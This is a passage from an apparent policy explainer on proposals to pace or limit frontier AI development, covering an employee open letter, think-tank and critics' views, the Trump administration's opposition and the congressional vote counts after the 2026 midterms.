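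Employees of AI companies have also asked governments to intervene, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." Their request makes sense in a race, since one employee or even one company can't slow the others down. Fist, Khan and colleagues, most of them at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, partly because a government might implement it badly. They think the evidence points to rapid progress towards automated AI research, but that it is unclear how much this would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. They would prepare thresholds now and, if a developer crossed one, give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

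Other critics think Amodei's limits are too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Case-by-case approval might therefore certify dangerous work as safe. Sanders and Casar would avoid this problem by banning superintelligence permanently, but regulators would still have to decide which systems the ban covers.

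The Trump administration opposes mandatory limits. Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and said that strong regulation would drive the companies asking for it "into oblivion and bankruptcy." He also argued that the government already has enough authority over these companies and that restrictions would help China. In June, his administration used export law to suspend Anthropic's models, which shows that it has some power to stop a release. But this use of the law was improvised and gives developers no clear standard to meet.

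Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans dependent on Chinese AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* rejects the idea of a race that the US must win whatever the consequences. But the administration's argument doesn't require a permanent winner. If more capable AI brings military or economic advantages, limiting only American developers would sacrifice some of those advantages. The size of the loss depends on how far ahead American developers are and whether China would accept limits of its own, and neither side of this debate can be sure of either.

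The midterm elections in November 2026 made federal limits more likely, though not easy to pass. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 seats in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could get them. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to join every Democrat.

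Wiblin thinks narrower measures could win broad support, including a requirement that companies protect their models from Chinese theft before they train more powerful ones. This rule would limit training only for developers with poor security, and they could lift the limit by improving their security.
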